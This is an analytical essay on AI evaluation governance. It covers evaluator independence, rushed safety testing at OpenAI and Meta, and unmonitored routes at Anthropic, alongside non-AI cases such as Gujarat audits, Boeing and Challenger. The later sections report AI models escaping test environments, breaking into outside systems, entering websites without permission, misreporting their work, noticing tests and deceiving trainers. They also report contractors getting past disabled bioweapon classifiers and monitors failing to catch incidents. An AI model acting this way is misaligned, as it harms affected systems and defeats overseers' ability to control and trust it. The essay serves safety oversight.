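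The reformed plants also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants six months after the last audits. The fall came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extreme plants account for a good part of the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the regulator, which usually threatened plants with closure or had their electricity cut off when they polluted at more than ten times the limit, but seldom when they were only slightly over. So truthful reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

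Every reformed plant got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would have worked separately. With random assignment but no repeat readings, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was given. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would profit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings. Some evidence suggests that the bonus had its own effect, since reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. An AI company that only moved its evaluators' salaries to another department's budget would have little reason to expect the same 80% improvement.

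Pollution is also much easier to measure again than most AI risks. A technician can go back to the same chimney ten days later, and a second team could rerun the broadband company's refund questions and compare scores. However, nobody can use a repeat measurement to check an estimate of the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon next year. Evaluators' pay can't depend on the accuracy of judgements like that, because nobody will know how accurate they were for years, if ever. The sincere bias seen in the auditor experiments is also likely to be strongest in these judgements. Much of the problem in Gujarat was simpler, since auditors wrote down numbers that they hadn't measured.

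Gujarat later changed its audit scheme because of the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that adopt only part of the reform. The rules require random assignment of auditors to projects, but another clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by the project's own developer. The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines.

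### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of the regulator's certification work because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner. Under an arrangement in place since 2009, Boeing selected some of its own staff, called authorised representatives, to make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing also paid them, and its managers supervised them.

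The 737 MAX was certified under this arrangement. It had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee investigated and reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld a simulator result from the FAA. In that test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. In some other instances, authorised representatives raised concerns within Boeing but didn't take them to the FAA.

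The committee also obtained a survey of authorised representatives that Boeing conducted in 2016, while the MAX was being certified. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure changed any particular finding, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But if more than a quarter of the people who are supposed to report pressure are afraid to, a lack of complaints is not good evidence that the arrangement works.

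Moving all the work to the FAA wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. The same investigation found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the representatives, and supervisors who interfere with them can face fines. The Act also protects the representatives' direct communication with the FAA. In 2024, an expert panel set up by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the representatives' management had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs.

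### Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

No one has run an experiment like the Gujarat one on AI companies. The closest evidence from before the current generation of models comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, whose job was to find and reduce harms such as discrimination in their employers' products.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. Most described their companies' responsible AI work as reactive, prompted by bad publicity or other outside pressure. Many did this work on top of their official jobs, and their companies gave them little credit for it when judging performance. An employee in that position can raise a problem, but doing so takes time away from work that counts towards a promotion.

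*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on about 25 interviews with people trying to build ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Companies set numerical goals, and ethical problems were hard to express in numbers. The interviewees also had to persuade product teams they couldn't instruct, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to do this. Ali and colleagues concluded that people who raised problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

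Both studies had small samples, and people whose job is to advocate for ethics may well feel that their companies give it too little weight. Neither study compared findings under different reporting lines. The interviewees also differed from today's evaluation teams, who test against publicly stated capability thresholds and often have a formal place in the release process. That should make these teams harder to ignore, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes companies pressing safety teams to narrow their work.

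### The case for evaluators close to the product

The argument for leaving the broadband analysts where they are is serious. They know what "credit" means on an old tariff, they hear about late changes to the assistant because they sit near the developer who makes them, and the product owner trusts them. Accountants have long argued, similarly, that an auditor who also advises a company understands its complicated accounts better. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the people with the most at stake often know the most.

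The trade-off between inside and outside evaluators depends on what share of serious faults they find, what share of those they plainly report, and what share of the reports managers act on. Suppose an insider finds 90% of serious faults but plainly reports only 70% of those, while an outsider finds 70% and reports them all. Managers then hear about 63% of the faults from the insider and 70% from the outsider. To do better than the outsider on this measure, the insider would have to report more than about 78% of what they find. But if managers act on 90% of the insider's reports and 60% of the outsider's, they fix 57% of the faults with the insider and only 42% with the outsider.

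These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI evaluation teams. The claim that managers pay more attention to insiders is probably the weakest part of the argument. Arthur Andersen had an internal group of experts whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The group objected to the handling of Enron's accounts, and top management overruled it. Managers may listen to insiders when the fix is easy, which is the case most people remember, and ignore them when it threatens an important client or a launch date.

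Evaluators can keep most of the advantages of working close to the product team without working for the product owner. The two analysts could stay at the same desks and attend the same meetings while another executive sets their budget and pay. Banking regulators have long wanted the people who validate a bank's models to be similarly independent of those who build them. Hiring outsiders wouldn't avoid the problem, since the developer usually controls their fees and access too. The analysts' annual review would still be hard to keep independent, because the product owner has seen more of their work than anyone else and the other executive will probably ask for the product owner's opinion.

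## Deadlines, competition and shortened testing

Analysts who no longer report to the product owner still have to meet the product owner's deadline. The broadband company wants its assistant live before the January price rise. Suppose the plan allowed nine weeks to build it and three to test it, but building takes eleven. The date of the price rise is fixed, so the analysts get one week, although nobody decided to test less. A 22% overrun in development has cut testing time by two thirds.

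### How testing absorbs a delay

Testing gets shortened because it comes last and because the cut is hard to see. If the developer had left out the refund tool, the product owner would have noticed at the first demonstration. But an assistant that the analysts tested for one week looks the same as one they tested for three, and the slide shows a percentage either way.

The miss rate changes much more, though. Suppose each week of testing catches 40% of the faulty candidates that earlier weeks let through. Three weeks of testing then miss 0.6³, or about 22%, of the faulty candidates, and one week misses 60%. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 200 of them faulty, cutting testing from three weeks to one raises the share of passed systems with a serious fault from 5.4% to 13.6%.

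Real tests probably lose more than that, because testers tend to run the quick checks first and drop the slow ones. The broadband analysts can rerun 400 archive questions in an afternoon, but they need days to write and grade long arguments with a persistent customer. Someone who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Even good testers would probably have missed them in a week.

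A company can save time by testing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training is finished. OpenAI, for example, gives early checkpoints to its outside testers. Testing a checkpoint can be sound if the company sets its danger threshold low enough that a somewhat more capable final model would still be safe. It also depends on what training remains after the test. The last tenth of the initial training on large amounts of text may change the model little, but the later training that shapes how it follows instructions can change it a lot in a short time.

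OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024. According to *Scope of testing*, a passage from the o1 safety report, OpenAI ran some tests on a "near-final" checkpoint and others on the 5 December version. In between, it had trained the model to follow instructions and formats better. OpenAI judged that its earlier results on the most serious dangers still applied. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that some of the published safety scores therefore belonged to a different model. The extra training could matter, because a model that follows instructions better is also likely to follow harmful ones better unless its safeguards improve too. OpenAI may well have been right that the difference was small, but readers of the report could easily mistake the company's opinion about the released model for a test result.

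Test findings can also arrive after the decision to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its *GPT-4o System Card* records that more than 100 outside red teamers worked from early March to late June. Some of the later testing was reasonable, because OpenAI held back the model's new speech features until later that summer. But a red teamer who found a serious problem with the text features in June could only ask OpenAI to repair or withdraw a product that millions of people were already using. Managers are likely to want stronger evidence for that than for delaying a release.

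### Compressed testing at OpenAI

The GPT-4o launch was also the first well-documented case of a developer rushing its safety tests to meet a launch date. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, quoted three people familiar with the launch, who said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a date in May. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

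OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said the tests had taken a single week, which was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", a word that the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* also reports. Both accounts can be true, because a team can finish every test on its list in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. GPT-4o was much weaker than later models and probably didn't have the catastrophic abilities the team was looking for, so the hurried tests are likely to have given the right answer.

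On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, citing eight people familiar with the work (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to assess GPT-4. One person who was testing a model at the time of the report called the change "reckless" and said more caution was needed, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

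The sources also said that OpenAI had dropped some of the most expensive work. To measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can first train it further on specialist material, which requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Its safety report for the o3-mini model gave a result for GPT-4o after extra training but none for the newer models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

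Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that it had automated much of the testing and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Automation partly answers the complaint, since a computer can now do in hours some of the grading that took people weeks in 2023. But it doesn't address the extra training, which OpenAI could have done on newer models if it had allowed the time. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of quality by itself. Outsiders would also need to know which tests OpenAI had left out and whether the people who approved each release knew about the omissions.

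### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta saved time on the review that follows a test. For years, staff had reviewed changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and to users before release. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

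Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new or complicated cases, and that it would audit the automated decisions. The documents showed Meta was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them largely on how fast they launch products.

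The plan could free reviewers from trivial changes so that they can give more attention to serious ones, and software may give product teams more consistent answers than whichever reviewer is free. But the software relies on the questionnaire, so if a team doesn't realise its feature is risky and describes it as harmless, the software will classify it as low-risk. Meta's audits would find such mistakes only if auditors looked at the product itself as well as the answers. Nobody outside Meta has published the miss rate of either the old or the new reviews.

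### Normalisation of deviance

After a shortened test ends well, managers have an argument for shortening the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to treat the departure as the standard.

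Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint, so they accepted the damage and kept flying. When later flights brought worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Eventually, some officials described erosion a third of the way through a ring as a safety factor of three.

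The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature in which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers objected that the data didn't prove the cold was dangerous, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. She had expected to find them knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the schedule.

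The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 29% (0.95²⁴). Even a 12% risk per flight would produce such a record about one time in twenty. The record ruled out very high risks, but it couldn't show that the rings were safe enough to fly people.

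An AI developer's record is weaker still, since each new model can do things that the last one couldn't. The OpenAI reports fit the pattern of normalisation of deviance, with one rushed week of testing in 2024 becoming ordinary practice by 2025, but they don't establish it. Nobody has published what OpenAI's managers compared the later schedules with, and automation would have shortened them anyway. A company can guard against the problem by recording what it skipped and why, and by comparing the next schedule with the original plan.

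### Rivals and the clauses about them

A developer that tests for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both test for the same length of time, they get 50 each, but if only one tests briefly, it launches first and gets 70. Faulty releases cost a company 5 on average after long tests and 15 after short ones.

| | Rival tests for longer | Rival tests briefly |
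|---|---|---|
| Company tests for longer | 45 | 25 |
| Company tests briefly | 55 | 35 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 10 more by testing briefly. Both companies reason this way and earn 35 each, although they would have earned 45 each if both had tested for longer. The incentive to test briefly disappears only if faulty releases after short tests cost the company more than 25. Other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous AI system, so a company that counts only its own losses will test even less than it should.

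Developers have responded by adding clauses about rivals to their safety frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also said it would make the change only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had included a similar clause in a footnote since October 2024.

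In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

These arguments have some force. If criminals can already get help from one company's model, a second company that withholds a similar model prevents little harm. But every developer can make the same argument, and most probably believe they are the careful one. To use its clause, OpenAI must also judge the danger of a rival's system that it may have had only days to examine. If it overestimated that danger, it would lower the safeguards on its own product. The promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because it lets outsiders check the company's reasoning.

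Even without such a clause, a promise to stop can be hard to apply. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI, which would have to pause, also decides whether its models have reached that level.

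OpenAI does sometimes delay a model deliberately. In August 2026 it delayed Astra while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The following month it paused the training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company had planned to launch it in October, but in internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without permission. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

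So internal tests can stop a launch even when the company has a date in mind. But conditions that month were unusual. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and the heads of rival companies were also calling for a slowdown, which made it easier to delay. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra and two other models earlier in September, at what Gangwar (2026) described as "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

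### Robinson's resignation and the case for iterative deployment

Five days after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left the company. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

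Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. Arithmetic largely supports the first claim. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 46% over 12 launches and 90% over 45. The second claim matters more, because if a company halves its failure rate while the average failure becomes ten times as harmful, its expected harm is five times as large.

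Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, which translates much of his essay into Chinese, gives his reasons for thinking OpenAI was far from this. He had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and staff were too rushed to consider major changes. In one incident after the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Robinson also called for new science to establish, before companies build much stronger systems, that a model will behave safely when nobody is watching. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports his warning that models are getting better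 at noticing tests, so more time for the same tests might not be enough.

OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The recent delays support the claim about holding models back. The other measures are mostly improvements in progress, and they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI took enough care with earlier launches.

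The best case for iterative deployment is that some faults are too rare for any practical test to find. Suppose the broadband assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 chats. A test with 400 questions has a 0.4% chance of showing this at all, and the analysts would need about 300,000 realistic chats for a 95% chance. A service with a million chats a day would produce about ten such answers on its first day. A small team also can't draw out everything that internet users will after release, as *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out, though the essay concludes from this that developers should set their danger thresholds lower. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, bluntly made the commercial case for early release in 2023: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative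 Artificial Intelligence* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

Taken literally, that standard would block almost every release, because no test can show that a system has no rare faults. Many of the rules in aviation, which Robinson holds up as a model, also came from crashes. Iterative deployment works well when somebody notices the fault early, the harm is small and the company can undo the release, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. A company can make these conditions more likely by starting with 1% of its users. If it handles a million chats a day, that 1% would produce about 10,000, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 chats would still turn up after about ten days, with a hundredth of the harm per day.

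None of this helps if the first failure is irreversible, or if users don't recognise it as a failure. OpenAI has argued that powerful AI will arrive in steps, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls the company's position strong given its assumptions but disputes several of them. If a new model can suddenly do something much more dangerous than the previous one could, the lessons from the previous model may not be enough.

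Several of the 2026 failures happened before the models had any customers. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and one of the two models was unreleased. Robinson's complaint about trial and error covers those failures too, but OpenAI can't defend them by pointing to what it learns from the public. A later launch wouldn't have prevented them, since a model can do damage during the tests meant to show whether it's safe.

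## Risks that nobody was assigned to test

Extra testing time helps only with the risks that somebody thought to test. Suppose the broadband company's analysts get their three weeks back. They spend them testing the chat window on the company's website, because the product owner's list of risks is about customers who use it: wrong answers, rudeness and excessive refunds. But shop staff also use the assistant on their tablets, and an outside call centre reaches it through a connection that a developer set up for a trial. The people who wrote the list overlooked these uses because they had built a website assistant and were thinking of the website.

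### How the list limits the test

Suppose that 80% of faulty candidates have a fault that can show up on the website, while the other 20% fail only on the tablets or at the call centre. If c is the share that the tests can reach and m is the miss rate within that share, the overall miss rate is

1 − c × (1 − m).

A test that misses 10% of the faults on the website therefore misses 28% of faulty candidates overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 200 of them faulty, this raises the share of passed systems with a serious fault from 2.6% to 6.9%. Even a perfect website test would leave the share at 5%. The company would do better to run its ordinary test on the tablets and at the call centre as well, which would bring the share back to 2.6%.

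Developers of the most capable models also work from lists. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 each assess four dangers, none of which is hacking: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and AI that speeds up research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, points out that hacking has no chapter or rating of its own in the second report, yet drove more of the changes in it than anything else. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" mainly because of what happened in cybersecurity tests. The company therefore had to report its most important news of the summer in a chapter about a different danger, though there is a case for a short list, since Anthropic limits these reports to the worst catastrophes and deals with other harms elsewhere.

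One of the eight claims in the August report is that Anthropic has identified the threats from misaligned models well enough. The company lists eight ways such a model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that if the company designed its defences with those eight threats in mind, success against them is little evidence that the defences would stop a ninth. A fairer check would use threats the designers hadn't seen, as a fair test uses unseen questions, so somebody else would have to think of them.

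### Epic's sepsis model

Builders also make assumptions about data, as American hospitals learned from a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment works best if it starts early. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sold the model to calculate each patient's risk regularly, so that staff could act before the patient became seriously ill. Epic had developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

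*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

Epic had measured the model by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues got 0.63. At the score the hospital used to trigger alerts, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It picked out just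 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't promptly treated with antibiotics.

Much of the gap came from which scores each side counted. When Wong and colleagues also included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. So the model was fairly good at recognising sepsis that had already started, but hospitals had bought it to warn them beforehand. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

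Epic objected that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a reasonable defence of the alert threshold, which a hospital can lower to catch more cases, though this also produces more false alarms. It doesn't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account. In October 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use, had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, and had made the model depend less on antibiotic orders.

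Later work on the original version made the timing problem look worse. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again used Michigan records and found an area under the curve of 0.62 for scores calculated before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded scores calculated after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

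Hospitals still don't always make the local checks that Epic came to recommend. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, but only 44% had tested them locally for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and could have counted a brief look as a test. When a supplier has tested its model on three health systems and a hospital relies on the supplier's figures, each can assume that the other has checked whether the model works on that hospital's patients.

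### Contractor traffic without filters

Anthropic's best-documented gap was in the routes by which people could reach its models. The company runs classifiers, programs that read conversations with its models and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge the answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

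The cause was a single flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. No warning could therefore reach a reviewer. An empty record could mean that nobody was misusing the models or that nothing was being recorded, and a reviewer could not tell which from the record alone. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found about 1,200 that looked high-risk, or more than a hundred a month. The original classifiers would have picked out a somewhat different set, but anyone who knew about the traffic should have found it odd that so much of it produced no warnings for months.

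In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." The safeguards it cited included its classifiers, which it tested with bug bounties and other simulated attacks, and manual vetting of users exempt from them. Those statements may have been accurate for customers. The contractors were in effect exempt too, but outside vendors had vetted them, and many of the vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Bounty hunters look for prompts that get past a running filter, so they could have done their work well for years without finding the platform where the filter was off. thezvi notes that someone who boasts of getting around the classifiers may well have used a route where they weren't running.

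Anthropic later acknowledged that in February it hadn't considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it corrected the February rating to "low," separately from the change in its rating for misaligned models. Even if all the evidence behind the February rating was true, the rating was wrong because the assessment had left out the 50,000 people on those platforms.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

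| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Contractors' deliberate attack exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor conversations | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help over weeks. thezvi disputes the reasoning about length, because an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

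The search is decent evidence against large-scale misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker. Nobody has published how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, and reading the ones it flagged can't show that. The light sampling of one group is also a concern, because Anthropic says in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a role deliberately attacking the models would have been enough. Finding nothing bad in 30 of the 378 transcripts still leaves room for about thirty bad ones, at the 95% confidence level. Staff could have read all 378 in a few days.

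A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this only when an outsider tipped it off in April 2026, and it closed the route within hours. This happened on the same platforms that its February assessment had left out.

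Anthropic wrote that the contractor gap suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." That is the right inference, but a company that had found nothing might have felt reassured. Anthropic's August report also describes misconfigured filters that, for several generations of models, failed to keep certain transcripts of models deceiving their trainers out of the training data. Anthropic discovered this only when it investigated a recent model's odd behaviour. The company says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same ones. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that rivals have fewer gaps or that they haven't looked.

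### Test records that nobody reviewed in time

Unlike the contractor case, where there were no warnings, Anthropic had records from its cybersecurity evaluations but took months to read the relevant ones. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress complained that the incidents had happened without Anthropic's knowledge.

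The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and went through 141,006 test runs. Greg Casar (2026), the congressman who led the inquiry, wrote in September that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three. There was a fourth, from January, which the company didn't discover until August. The same partner had built all four evaluations. The full search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

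Casar's best question was whether anyone had collected the network logs of the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He had asked it in August, and by his account Anthropic's reply didn't address it. The partner controlled the connection and Anthropic had the transcripts, so each could have assumed that the other would notice a problem. That is a guess, but it fits what the company has said. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment itself. The company had spent the spring extending its monitoring of AI agents inside the company, but "what this work missed was evaluations," above all those run by third parties. For most of them, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

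Reading a random sample of transcripts works well for finding common faults but badly for rare ones. If six runs out of 141,006 contain a serious incident and reviewers read a random 5% of transcripts, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six. At 0.2%, the rate that ai.rud.is gives for one broad class of Anthropic's internal traffic, the chance is about 1%. The company could have made detection much more likely by checking every run for one simple sign, such as any outgoing connection from an environment that was supposed to have none. Someone would have had to be responsible for that check and receive its alerts.

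The people who read a record may also not be responsible for acting on what it shows. Casar's letter notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its internal teams saw its models communicating without permission in late May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody escalated it. Some activity also leaves no record. In another case from Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging started agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and one agent deleted a large number of other jobs. The deletion was discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm this.

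### Inventories, owners and planted faults

An inventory of every route by which a request can reach a model, and of the safeguards on each, could have revealed the contractor gap. But if the builders write it from memory, they will forget the same routes that they forgot to test. It is safer to start from records that don't depend on what anyone thinks the product includes. Every exchange uses computing power, so a company can compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its filters examined. At Anthropic, the difference on the contractor platforms would have been about 400,000 a day. The broadband company could make a similar check using its monthly bill for the assistant, which would include the call centre's forgotten trial.

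Each route needs a named owner who regularly confirms that its safeguards work. Anthropic did something similar with the practice environments where it trains its models. By spring 2026 it was making them faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. It asked each environment's owner to test and repair it, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before going back into use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. This is one company's account of its own clean-up, with no comparison group, but it suggests how many faults can accumulate when checking is a shared duty. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer. An owner who needs a route to stay open has a reason to do the same, so someone else should be able to see the dismissed warnings.

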